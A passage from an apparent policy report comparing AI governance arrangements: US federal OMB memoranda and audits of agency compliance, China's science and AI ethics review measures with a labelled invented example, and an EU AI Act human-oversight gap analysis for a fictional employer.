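The Trump administration replaced this in April 2025 with memorandum M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which kept most of the earlier requirements. Agencies still need a chief AI officer and a public inventory of their AI uses, and the 24 larger agencies also need a governance board.

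They must also follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and detecting benefit fraud. For each one, the agency must:

- test the system before deployment
- write an impact assessment
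- monitor the system's performance
- train its operators
- provide human oversight
- offer a route for appeals
- let users and the public give feedback

If an agency hadn't done all this by 3 April 2026, it had to stop using the system. The 2024 memorandum had set a similar deadline of 1 December 2024 and allowed extensions of up to a year. The deadline in its replacement was 16 months later than the original one.

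An agency can legitimately avoid the practices in several ways. An official can document that a system on the presumed list doesn't meet the definition, and notify the chief AI officer. In 2024, only the chief AI officer could make that determination. The chief AI officer can also certify a pilot of limited scale and duration, or waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase risks overall or seriously obstruct critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year, and publish a summary with the justification. Agencies can set stricter rules, and the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to The National Law Review.

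### What the memoranda leave to agencies

The table compares the rules for the governance board with the ten-item checklist.

| Item | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | The agency's use of AI, including barriers to it and risks from it | Issues related to the use of AI |
| Appointment and removal | Deputy secretary chairs and shouldn't hand the role to others | Chair at deputy secretary level or equivalent |
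| Membership and conflicts of interest | Fifteen fields, from cybersecurity to civil rights; no rule on stepping aside | Eight of those fields always and six "when relevant"; no rule on stepping aside |
| Trigger | None for bringing a system to the board | None for bringing a system to the board |
| Access to information | No stated right, though the vice-chair keeps the central records | The same |
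| Procedure | At least two full meetings a year; no quorum or voting rule | No minimum number of meetings, quorum or voting rule |
| Decision right | To "govern" AI use; the board may also serve as a system's independent evaluator | To "coordinate and govern"; no stated power over a single system |
| Escalation and override | No route from a reviewer to the board | No route from a reviewer to the board |
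| Resources | Agency head must consider what is necessary and may request more | Agency must allocate "appropriate resources" |
| Records | Public inventory, compliance plan and waiver summaries; no board minutes | The same |

OMB specified in unusual detail who should be on agencies' AI governance boards, but said very little about what the members should do. In 2025 it dropped equity from the list of fields to be represented, along with its suggestion that agencies consider including their inspector general's office.

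Officials much lower in the agency decide on individual systems. Under the 2025 memorandum, an official at the "lowest appropriate level" accepts the risk and signs the impact assessment. OMB encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the results the system is supposed to deliver. Before the official signs, a reviewer inside the agency who took no part in developing the system comments on the assessment, and the official must receive those comments.

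Suppose the reviewer finds that a fraud-detection model flags disabled claimants twice as often as others, for no good reason. The official who reads this finding may have a target for recovering money. OMB doesn't require the official to get the reviewer's agreement, or anyone to tell the board that the two disagree. The 2024 wording was firmer because it required the independent evaluation to ensure that the system's expected benefits outweighed its risks.

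Deciding only the disputed cases at this level would be practical. The deputy secretary of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) can't study all 90 high-impact systems the department has in use, but could study the three or four on which a reviewer and a manager disagree. An agency could require this by adding one sentence to its board's charter.

Members of the public can't do much to enforce these duties either. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, distinguish a duty that binds an agency from a right that an affected person can invoke. They note that the 2025 memorandum kept human oversight and appeals but removed the earlier requirements to notify people and let them opt out. Even the 2024 memorandum stated that it created no rights for the public. Enforcement therefore depends on OMB, auditors, and anyone who reads the inventories.

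### Forty-five requirements, checked from outside

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) did this kind of checking on earlier federal AI rules in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, covering two executive orders, from 2019 and 2020, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They went through the texts line by line and counted each mandated action as a separate requirement, for a total of 45. They then searched publicly available information for evidence that the government had carried out each one, and could verify fewer than 40%.

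Splitting the text into single actions matters because one sentence often contains several. The 2025 memorandum, for example, requires each agency to submit a compliance plan to OMB and post it on the agency's website. An outsider can quickly verify the posting but may never find evidence of the submission. Because some duties leave no public trace, a government that did everything it promised would still score below 100% on a test like this.

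The "fewer than 40% verified" figure doesn't mean that the government ignored the rest. A missing public record is very weak evidence that an agency failed to hold a required meeting or prepare a required internal plan. But if the agency had to publish something and a careful search finds nothing, the agency probably failed to do so.

The second half of the study concerns the duty to publish an inventory of AI uses, and its finding is harder to dismiss. Lawrence and colleagues looked at up to 220 agencies and found that nearly half had published no inventory. An agency that uses no AI has nothing to list, so the researchers also looked for signs of AI use and found that some of the agencies without an inventory were demonstrably using machine learning. It takes both the missing inventory and the evidence of AI use to support the conclusion that an agency failed to meet this duty.

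The study is weaker on causes. In an earlier white paper, Lawrence and colleagues read the results as a sign of a "leadership vacuum and capacity gap". That is plausible, but it is hard to tell from public records whether an agency lacked staff or didn't know the rule applied to it.

### What auditors found with inside access

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can ask for internal documents and interview officials. In a 2023 review of 23 agencies, GAO found that ten had met all the AI requirements specific to them, twelve had met some, and one was exempt. One cause of the gaps that GAO found, unrelated to capacity, was that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had never communicated which agencies it expected to fulfil certain requirements.

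These results are consistent with the Stanford figure. GAO counted agencies, and put an agency that missed one of several duties in the "some" column, while Lawrence and colleagues counted requirements and credited only work that left public evidence.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 94 government-wide requirements and ten executive branch groups with an oversight or advisory role. GAO included only requirements with current or future deliverables, so the rise from 45 to 94 doesn't measure growth. The total also doesn't show how many agencies fulfil the requirements. A complete gap analysis of 24 agencies would now mean checking up to 2,256 agency-requirement pairs, each with its own search.

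In 2026 GAO published several narrower findings, including one about OMB's own guidance. Collins (2026), in *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*, reports that the guidance fully addressed only two of ten privacy challenges identified by GAO's expert panel and partially addressed the other eight. For instance, GAO found that OMB hadn't clearly explained how to audit systems that process sensitive information. An agency could therefore follow all of the guidance and still have a serious privacy problem that a comparison with OMB's text wouldn't reveal.

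GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) looked at how agencies buy AI. OMB wants them to share what they learn from their purchases, but officials at the VA, the General Services Administration and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security said they weren't prepared to do so. The agencies had received OMB's instruction, but their own policies didn't require the people who sign the contracts to collect these lessons. All four agencies agreed to change their policies.

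### Five years at the Small Business Administration

The Small Business Administration (SBA) shows that a missing public record can look different from inside the agency. A 2020 executive order and a 2022 law have required federal agencies to publish AI inventories. The SBA published its first on 12 March 2026, after missing a January deadline. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* reconstructs what happened in the meantime.

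The SBA adopted a machine learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loans, but from 2021 to 2023 SBA officials believed they had no AI to report. They had asked about AI only within the chief information officer's office, so they didn't hear about the tool, which was used elsewhere in the agency.

In 2024 the SBA introduced a central form for reporting AI and compiled an internal list of 21 uses in various stages of adoption. The agency said on its website that it would publish an inventory by December, but none appeared. Officials couldn't tell GAO why, or whether the agency had sent the list to OMB. Nobody had documented the key decisions, and the staff responsible had left.

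A researcher working from public records would have written "no inventory found" for each of those four years. With its greater access, GAO found that the SBA had compiled a list for 2024 but hadn't published it. Even the SBA can't establish whether it submitted the list, because it lacks the records. The agency needed those records for its own use as well as for outsiders.

GAO recommended written policies and procedures, with named roles. The SBA agreed, and a bill before Congress would give the agency 45 days to submit a plan for making such changes. As of February 2026, officials were still working out how to cover the vacant responsibilities.

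### Following a system through the rules

The Department of Agriculture has a compliance plan, a chief AI officer and, since May 2026, a critical inspection report, so readers can see where its oversight might miss a high-impact system. The department's uses of AI include estimating corn and soybean yields and making recommendations during the permitting process, according to Government Executive's *USDA is using AI, but doesn’t have the required controls* (2026). A yield estimate probably isn't high-impact, but the permitting tool could be if officials treat its recommendation as a principal basis for granting or refusing a permit.

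The tool should first appear in the inventory. The department reports about 84 uses of AI but relies on its offices to report them once a year, according to FEDmanager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*. The inspection report warns that depending mainly on self-reporting "can create a false sense of security". An office that buys the tool in February might not report it for months, or might never report it if it doesn't think of the tool as AI.

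Software that gains AI features after purchase is even harder to find. In its compliance plan, USDA describes a process for reviewing generative AI in commercial products. The chief AI officer developed the process with the heads of technology and information security. The department planned to spend the 2026 fiscal year identifying which of its already authorised systems contain AI, so it evidently didn't have a complete list when it wrote the plan. It also cited limited funding.

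Somebody must then decide whether the permitting tool is high-impact. This seems to be where the department's procedure was weakest. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), the formal report of the inspection, recommended department-wide rules to ensure that staff assess whether uses are high-impact. The office also wanted a process to ensure a risk assessment and a security authorisation decision before the department permits an AI technology. Without these steps, the tool could be in daily use before anyone checked whether the minimum practices applied.

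If the department classified the tool as high-impact, an independent reviewer would comment, a responsible official would accept the risk, and the chief AI officer could waive a practice. The governance board might discuss the tool at any point, but OMB's rules never require it to.

The best public example of a system that received a waiver is a search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which finds lessons learned in relevant documents. The Department of Energy classifies it as not high-impact in its inventory but still fills in the fields for the minimum practices. Under independent review, the department states that its chief AI officer waived the practice and reported this to OMB, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. This is a bit puzzling, because a system that isn't high-impact needs no waiver. Perhaps the department changed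 the classification after granting the waiver, or was just being careful.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline for minimum practices. It compared their answers with the inventories they had posted by then.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
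| Labor | One high-impact use, with all practices reported as in place; an unstated number of other uses paused or discontinued |
| NASA | One high-impact use, with monitoring still in development and no completed independent review |
| State | One high-impact pilot retired; two other uses with no information about appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One use reclassified as not high-impact; one deployed high-impact use that didn't yet meet every requirement |
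| Energy | Two deployed uses reclassified as not high-impact; one waiver, at Los Alamos |
| General Services Administration | No uses stopped for non-compliance, but no risk levels in the inventory |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | No updated inventory and no reply |

FedScoop's figures add up to five uses withdrawn or moved back, three reclassified and one waived. They are too incomplete to give a government-wide compliance rate, because five large departments had published no update and some inventories omit the risk level. The VA accounts for nearly all the compliant systems in the table.

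Its four withdrawals are the closest these records come to showing that a rule stopped a system. The rule may not have caused all four, since agencies also retire software because it is old or unpopular. The State Department's retired use was a pilot that may simply have ended, and a department spokesperson said the department hadn't decommissioned anything.

Reclassification is just as hard to interpret. The Department of Energy reclassified two systems, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Decisions about people's rights aren't normally based on an assistant that drafts emails, so the new label may well be right. But the invented football match in the West Midlands Police report also came from a Copilot assistant, so the label is right only while staff use the tool as the classifying official expected.

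NASA's public inventory contradicts its spokesperson, who told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had proper guardrails. The inventory showed that the independent review of that use was unfinished. If the system was in operation, OMB's rule required NASA to stop using it, complete the review or obtain a waiver.

Even a complete inventory entry shows only that someone filled in the fields. The VA had the most thorough inventory of the agencies in the table, but the department's inspector general found that the veterans' health service had no formal mechanism to "identify, track, or resolve" risks from generative AI, according to FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*. Many of the VA's 90 systems do specific jobs, such as helping doctors review colonoscopies. A department can document those systems carefully while its clinicians use a general chatbot that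 nobody is tracking.

The right entry for the five departments that hadn't published an update is "not verified". Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, which might explain a late inventory, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution rejected that explanation because everyone had known the deadline for a year. The department's high-impact systems include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and match their faces against a database. The department may have completed every required practice for the app on time, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had done so or should have switched the app off.

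### Can the people promoting AI also restrain it?

The two people who lead an agency's AI governance board have good reasons to approve uses of AI. The chair is a deputy secretary, and OMB has told the chair's department to accelerate its use of AI. The vice-chair is the chief AI officer, whom OMB expects to "champion" the agency's AI goals. The chief AI officer also tracks the high-impact systems, certifies pilots and grants waivers.

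The Department of Agriculture had appointed a chief AI officer, as OMB required, but it had no policy on generative AI, although one was due in December 2025. According to Government Executive, the inspector general found that the department had prioritized using the technology over setting up controls.

The SBA blurred the roles differently, with its AI Governance Council and Data Governance Board running small AI pilots themselves in April 2026 to test the security, value and performance of various tools. That is a sensible way to learn about AI, but the council would be badly placed to judge whether its own pilots should continue.

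Someone on a governance board has to be able to enforce its decisions. A deputy secretary can order a bureau chief to switch off a popular system, find money for testing, and settle disputes between the lawyers and the programme staff. A privacy officer may be more sceptical but can't give that order. Hadley's interviewees also valued support from leaders. Axon's outside advisers couldn't stop the drone announcement.

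In March 2025 the SBA paused all its uses of AI pending a management review, and the pause was still in force more than a year later. Few ethics committees could have achieved that. Officials told GAO that the purpose was to check the systems against new executive orders and the priorities of a new chief information officer and chief AI officer. The pause shows that senior officials can stop AI when they want to, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would stop a system they wanted to keep.

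Replacing the deputy secretary with a more cautious but junior chair would probably make the board easier to ignore. A better remedy would be to require the deputy secretary to decide in writing whenever an independent reviewer objects to a high-impact system and the responsible official wants to proceed anyway. A chair who favours adoption could still approve the system, but would be personally responsible for a decision that a junior official can now make alone, and an inspector general could ask to see the reasons.

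OMB's 2024 requirement that boards meet twice a year would also be worth restoring, mainly because compliance is easy to check. Agencies already fill in compliance fields for each high-impact system. Adding a field for the date the board considered the system and what it decided would give outsiders their first regular evidence of whether these boards do anything.

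## China's ethics review committees: membership and deadlines set by rule

OMB's memoranda specify the chair's rank and the offices represented on a federal AI governance board, but let agencies decide how the board votes and how quickly. In 2023, ten Chinese ministries, academies and other national bodies issued trial measures (a type of regulation) on science and technology ethics review. The measures set the minimum size, quorum, voting rule and deadlines for ethics committees in many fields, including AI.

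Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a full translation of the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* in 2025. The measures took effect on 1 December 2023 and build on a 2022 policy of the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet. CSET has also translated that policy, as *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*.

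### A charter with the numbers filled in

Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that work in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up a committee if their research involves "sensitive" areas of ethics. The measures don't define "sensitive", so an organisation has some room to argue that it doesn't need a committee. An organisation without one must still commission another organisation's committee, in writing, to review any project that needs it.

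| Matter | Rule in the 2023 measures |
|---|---|
| Size | At least seven members, including a chair and deputy chairs |
| Kinds of member | Experts in the relevant science; people with backgrounds such as ethics and law; different genders; members from outside the organisation; in ethnic minority areas, people who know local conditions |
| Term | Up to five years, renewable |
| Quorum | Five members, drawn from the different categories |
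| Votes needed | Two-thirds of the members present |
| Possible decisions | Approve, approve with changes, demand changes and review again, or refuse |
| Normal deadline | 30 days after accepting the application, with extensions in special circumstances |
| Emergency deadline | 72 hours, including any second review by outside experts |
| Simplified review | At least two members, for minimal risks, small changes to an approved plan, or follow-ups where little has changed |
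| Follow-up | Generally at least every 12 months, with power to suspend or end the work |
| Appeal | In writing, to the same committee |
| Registration | On a national platform within 30 days of setting up the committee, then a yearly report by 31 March |

A committee needs the votes of two-thirds of the members attending to approve or refuse a project. If five attend, either decision takes four votes, so a three-to-two split in either direction leaves the project neither approved nor refused. The measures don't explain how to break this deadlock. In the meantime the work can't start, because carrying it out without approval is a violation. OpenAI's public documents, by contrast, don't make clear whether a model can go ahead when its committee hasn't answered.

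The measures also do not let managers overrule a refusal. Interfering with a review and going beyond what the committee approved are both violations. Under the written rules, a Chinese company's ethics committee therefore has far more power than Axon's board or Stanford's panel.

The simplified procedure is also well designed, because it saves a busy committee time on easy approvals without letting two people reject a project on their own. Two members can approve a low-risk project, but if either has doubts, the case goes to a full meeting.

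The rules on what triggers a review are weaker. Project staff first assess their own risks, using a method that the committee writes, and the project leader applies for review if the assessment shows that the work is covered. Research on people or animals is always covered. An AI project that involves neither is covered if it may pose ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. A team that plays down those risks might never apply, and the committee would find out only if somebody complained or checked.

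### The second review

For some activities, the committee's approval is only preliminary. The measures include a list of seven kinds of research that also need what the translation calls "expert reconsideration". Four are biomedical, such as altering the genes of human embryos. The other three cover many AI systems:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
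- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at risk

The organisation applies to a provincial authority or the national ministry for its industry, which sets up a panel of at least five people. The panel includes specialists in the field and experts in subjects such as ethics and law, but nobody from the committee that did the first review. It can only approve or disapprove, and generally has 30 days to decide. Approval requires votes from two-thirds of all the experts, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote.

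The organisation's own committee then makes the final decision "based on" the panel's opinion. Even if the committee disagrees, the panel's refusal is in practice a veto, because an organisation that starts listed work without passing both reviews commits a violation. Approved projects on the list need a follow-up review about every six months.

In *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, an analysis in a Chinese medical ethics journal, Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin (2024) praise this second review as a new model for research with larger ethical risks. They also credit the measures with clarifying which organisations are responsible.

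However, the panel judges only whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, without conducting a fresh review. It takes into account "the actual situation of China's S&T development", a phrase an expert could cite to justify leniency toward a strategically important project. The panel also sees only the cases that committees send it, and each committee decides whether a project is on the list. A committee could therefore avoid sending a case by reading "public opinion" narrowly.

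### Separate measures for AI

In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and ten other bodies published draft measures specifically on AI. Ten agencies adopted the final version on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, and published it at the start of April. It is now in force, still on a trial basis. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial translation.

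AI committees have to follow the 2023 rules on members and charters, so they still need at least seven members. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, a summary from a European standards office, says committees typically have at least five members, but five is the quorum.

The AI measures add more specific questions for reviewers about whether users can control and intervene in the system, whether its logs make each stage of its development and operation traceable, and whether the team has taken steps against "algorithmic exploitation". Geopolitechs connects the last of these with ride-hailing and food delivery, where algorithms manage workers. The measures also set tighter time limits. An applicant has three working days to appeal, and if the grounds are good, the committee must make a new decision within seven. In an emergency, the first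 review should take no more than 36 hours if a second review is required.

The biggest addition is the service centre, an outside body that reviews projects for organisations that can't do it themselves. A start-up with twelve employees would struggle to form a seven-member committee of people who knew enough and hadn't worked on the product. It can commission a centre instead. Centres must have full-time qualified staff, register on the national platform and accept government supervision. The measures promise more support for small firms, but they don't set fees or allocate money.

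The government's final text differs in several ways from its draft, which is available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026).

| Matter | Draft, August 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have a committee | Organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" | Organisations covered by the 2023 measures' requirement |
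| Service centres | Could do first and second reviews, with no ban on doing both for one project | Can do either, but not both for the same project |
| Risks that applicants assess | Those from intended use, misuse and abuse | Those from the expected application |
| Privacy | No separate heading among the review criteria | A separate heading |

The first two changes are improvements, because the draft would have let a company claim it lacked the means for a committee and let a centre check its own work. Some developers can probably still rely on a centre under the final version, since it refers back to the 2023 measures, which require a committee only where the research is sensitive. Geopolitechs, however, reads the final version as requiring a committee at every organisation that develops AI.

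If the unofficial translation is accurate, the third change could be a step backwards. The people who build an AI system rarely intend the worst things others do with it. A committee can still ask about misuse, but applicants no longer have an explicit duty to raise it.

### A recommendation algorithm, from application to follow-up

Suppose a company in Chengdu runs a video app with 40 million users and wants a new algorithm to decide which posts about current events users see first. (The company, the people and the dates are invented.) Its ethics committee has seven members. Five are employees, and the other two are a law professor and a sociologist.

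The project leader assesses the risks, concludes that the algorithm could affect public order, and applies for review. The application explains how the algorithm will work, how the team will test it, who will use it and where the data comes from. It also includes a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow the ethics rules. The committee accepts the application on 1 March, so it should decide by 31 March.

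Five members meet on 20 March. They ask whether users can turn the ranking off, and whether engineers could later trace why a false rumour reached a million people. Three members want to approve the plan as it stands. The other two object that the team intends to test only how long people keep watching. Three votes out of five aren't enough for approval, so the members negotiate. Four then vote to approve the project on the condition that the team adds an off switch, keeps better logs and tests how rumours spread.

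The company now needs the second review because the algorithm can influence public opinion. It applies to the provincial authority on 1 April and should hear back by 1 May. Four of the panel's five experts agree that the committee's opinion was reasonable. The committee makes its final decision on 4 May, about nine weeks after it accepted the application, and development can begin.

The company must register the project, with its plan and the results of both reviews, by 3 June. The first follow-up should take place by early November. In August, the team notices that posts that make people angry keep them watching, and it adjusts the algorithm to show more of them. The project leader has to report a change in risk promptly, and if the change is significant, both reviews start again. If the leader doesn't report it, the committee may not find out until November, after three months in which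 it could have suspended the work.

The second review might not take place. The AI measures allow an organisation to skip it when a system already goes through government registration, filing or approval and ethics is part of that process. Algorithmic recommendation is one of the areas the measures name. According to Geopolitechs, companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm. Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, describes a functioning ethics committee as a vital criterion when AI companies register their algorithms. The Chengdu company therefore has a good argument that filing replaces the expert panel.

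Filing with the government would be a poor replacement for outside ethics review before launch. Under China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, a company files within ten working days of launching a covered service, when millions of people may already be using it. Until then, only the company's own committee would have reviewed the project's ethics.

The exemption could matter just as much for generative AI, which the measures also name. Developers must register public chatbots and image generators with the government, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* counts 302 registered systems by the end of 2024. Concordia AI, which follows Chinese AI safety policy, compares the process to a licensing regime that tests for content and discrimination, among other concerns. It is unknown how many of these systems would otherwise need an expert panel, but a popular chatbot can influence public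 opinion.

### Evidence of practice

There is much more evidence of Chinese authorities building this system than of committees using it to change or stop projects. By November 2023, the national registration platform had a user manual, the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China's *国家科技伦理管理信息登记平台建设项目用户操作手册* (2023), which gives separate procedures for registering committees and listed activities. The science ministry should therefore know roughly how many committees exist, but no total seems to be public. There also appears to be no Chinese counterpart to Hadley's interviews that describes how AI committees in universities and companies reach decisions.

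Local governments have added rules and institutions. In December 2024 Chongqing's Science and Technology Bureau (2024) issued review guidelines that make AI a separate category and cover its supply and use as well as its development. Shanghai's Science and Technology Commission reports that the city formed its first science ethics committee, adopted working rules and held a first meeting. The report is evidence that the committee has met, but it doesn't show what the members decided.

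Most of the activity on AI dates from 2026. In May the industry ministry launched a pilot programme in provinces and cities that host national zones for AI development, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Jiang Huizi's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026) reports that by late August the ministry was organising reviews in several cities. In June the social networking company Soul App announced an AI ethics and governance committee, according to The Paper's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026). As Google's external council showed, an announcement is weak evidence that a committee will work in practice.

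Neither the 2023 measures nor the AI measures set their own scale of fines. The 2023 measures leave penalties to other laws, and the AI measures refer to laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. A company has to consult those laws to find out what it risks by skipping a review. Organisations investigate their own staff first, but a higher authority takes over when the organisation or its leaders are under suspicion. The rules don't show how often penalties have been imposed.

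The government could answer many of these questions by publishing figures from its own platform, where companies must register approved projects that are on the high-risk list and report on their committees every year. The provincial authorities and ministries that organise the expert panels also know how many projects the panels have rejected. The 2023 measures require organisations to publish their review procedures but not their decisions.

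### Independence and expertise

Detailed rules close part of the gap between a requirement and a working committee. A Chinese company can't form an ethics committee from just three engineers, or leave an application unanswered for half a year without setting a new deadline. An inspector can check both with a list of members and a calendar. While the AI measures were in draft, Xinmin Evening News' *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (2025) argued that committees could build ethics into an organisation's structure through guidance, supervision and training. In Yao's *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (2026), Wei Yiming, an industry expert, called the final version "an important extension, refinement and improvement" of the existing rules.

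The rules are much less specific about independence from the employer. Organisations must ensure that their committees work independently, but the measures don't specify who chooses the members or who can dismiss them. They require outsiders without setting a minimum share, so most members can be employees. An engineer who votes against the algorithm may later have to ask its sponsor for a promotion, while the law professor in Chengdu can return to the university. An executive who threatened that engineer would be interfering with the review, but few employees would want to try to prove that this had happened.

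A company could reduce the problem by adopting the rules on appointment and removal that Schuett and colleagues recommend. Each committee writes its own charter, and the measures don't forbid such clauses. But a company that doesn't want an independent committee has no reason to add them.

Expertise is also hard to create by regulation. Liu Junrong, who directs a humanities and social sciences institute at Guangzhou Medical University, said in an interview about medical AI that ethics committees vary widely in ability between institutions. Zhang Fan (2026) reports in *AI与伦理* that Liu wants committees to include specialists in the technology under review or at least hire independent advisers. Liu also warned that recognising another institution's review mustn't leave the work unreviewed. The AI measures allow such recognition in joint projects, so a demanding committee could end up relying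 on a lenient one.

Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in November 2026 that technology ethics has consensus but lacks action, because its principles come without concrete standards. She was speaking at the first annual meeting of China's new national society for science and technology ethics (Liu Yin, 2026, *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*). The AI measures are open to her criticism, since a committee must decide whether an algorithm's design is "reasonable" without being given a threshold.

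Guidance for particular fields can help committees that lack specialists. In August 2026 a subcommittee of China's national ethics commission issued guidelines on AI research with medical images, which Liu Yin (2026) describes in *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步*. The guidelines call for developers to repeat their tests on different scanners, in different hospitals and with different groups of patients. A committee without a radiologist can now ask for those results, though it may still need one to judge them.

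The second review partly makes up for a committee's dependence on its employer, because a government authority chooses the panel instead of the company. The state is closely involved at every level of the system. The Communist Party's Central Science and Technology Commission agreed to the 2023 measures before the ministries issued them, according to the science ministry's *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023). MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reports that a research arm of the industry ministry, which helps write the list of high-risk AI, is preparing a centre to review companies' AI and advise them.

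Outside observers emphasise this control. Geopolitechs describes the procedure as "quasi-administrative approval" that preserves the state's ultimate authority. The introduction to CSET's translation of the draft AI measures says the measures are meant partly to keep AI from undermining "the Communist Party-led social order". That is the translators' interpretation, as the draft itself refers to "public order".

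State involvement isn't always a defect. Governments around the world decide which medicines companies may sell, and a company is more likely to obey a panel that a ministry backs. For an AI system that reads X-rays, officials and patients mostly want the same thing. An algorithm that sways public opinion is different, because the government has its own interest in what people see. If provincial officials wanted the Chengdu app to promote their policies, the same provincial government would choose the experts who review the plan.

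## A worked gap analysis: from one EU requirement to a committee charter

The Chinese government has set a quorum and deadlines for ethics committees. The EU's AI Act gives far less detail to "deployers", the organisations that use an AI system in their work. Under Article 26(2), a deployer of a high-risk system must assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The full text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page doesn't mention a committee, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

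This gap analysis starts from that sentence and ends with a committee charter for an invented employer, a supermarket chain with 9,000 staff. About 60,000 people apply for jobs there each year. A tool from an outside supplier scores each application and recommends whom to reject, and a recruiter confirms the recommendations in batches.

### When the duty applies

Article 26 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. A summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), lists employment among these uses. For high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The EU's reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

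Some employers will have even longer. If a supplier first sold a particular model of hiring tool before December 2027, the high-risk rules cover it only once its design changes significantly. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An employer would be unwise to count on this exemption, because suppliers update their software often and the amending regulation doesn't define a significant change. Ordinary discrimination law applies in the meantime.

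The 2026 regulation also added Article 26 to the list of provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines, so employers may eventually get an official view of what "necessary" means. It weakened the Act's general duty on AI literacy, so employers no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. But the wording of Article 26(2) is unchanged, so a general online course might satisfy the literacy duty without giving an overseer the necessary competence.

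### Why a hiring tool might need a committee

A recruiter who reads one application at a time can spot a strange recommendation but can't see that the tool is rejecting too many older people, because that pattern appears only across hundreds of decisions. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies the totals and has the system retrained or redesigned. They add a compliance layer for people who enforce laws and contracts. They also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

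At the supermarket chain, no single employee can do all of this. The recruiters know what a good application looks like, a data analyst can compare rejection rates, a lawyer knows what counts as discrimination, and the purchasing department controls the contract. A decision to restart a suspended tool needs all four, and a committee is a practical way to bring them together.

A firm with 40 employees and one hiring tool could meet the duty with a capable manager and an outside adviser instead of a committee, which would mostly waste the firm's time. A committee also cannot replace the overseers, because Article 26(2) requires the employer to assign oversight to individual people.

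### The duty, word by word

Many employers may think they already comply. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether anyone on it understands the tool or could switch it off.

The table splits the duty into seven parts and marks where the chain's arrangements are missing, are weak or have no record of use. The chain can search its own files, so finding no record is much stronger evidence of a gap than it was for the researchers who checked US agencies from public records.

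| Words of the duty | Evidence that would meet it | What the chain has | Kind of gap | Repair | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "assign" | A dated note that gives someone the job of overseeing this tool | An organisational chart | Missing | Write the note | HR director |
| "natural persons" | Two names, so that one can cover for the other | A shared mailbox called "HR Systems" | Missing | Appoint an overseer and a deputy | HR director |
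| "competence" | Overseers who can explain the tool's limits and read its rejection rates by age and sex | A recruiter who knows hiring but has never seen the rates | Weak | Make a data analyst the deputy | Head of data |
| "training" | A dated exercise in which the overseers have to find a fault | A supplier's video on how to use the tool | Weak | Run a yearly exercise with a planted fault | Training manager |
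| "authority" | Written power to suspend the tool, and proof that it works | A policy that lets HR staff switch the tool off, which nobody has ever done | No record of use | Hold a drill and record it | Chief operating officer |
| "support" | Time, data and legal advice | No set hours; the supplier holds the figures | Weak | Set aside four hours a week; get weekly figures written into the contract | Head of purchasing |
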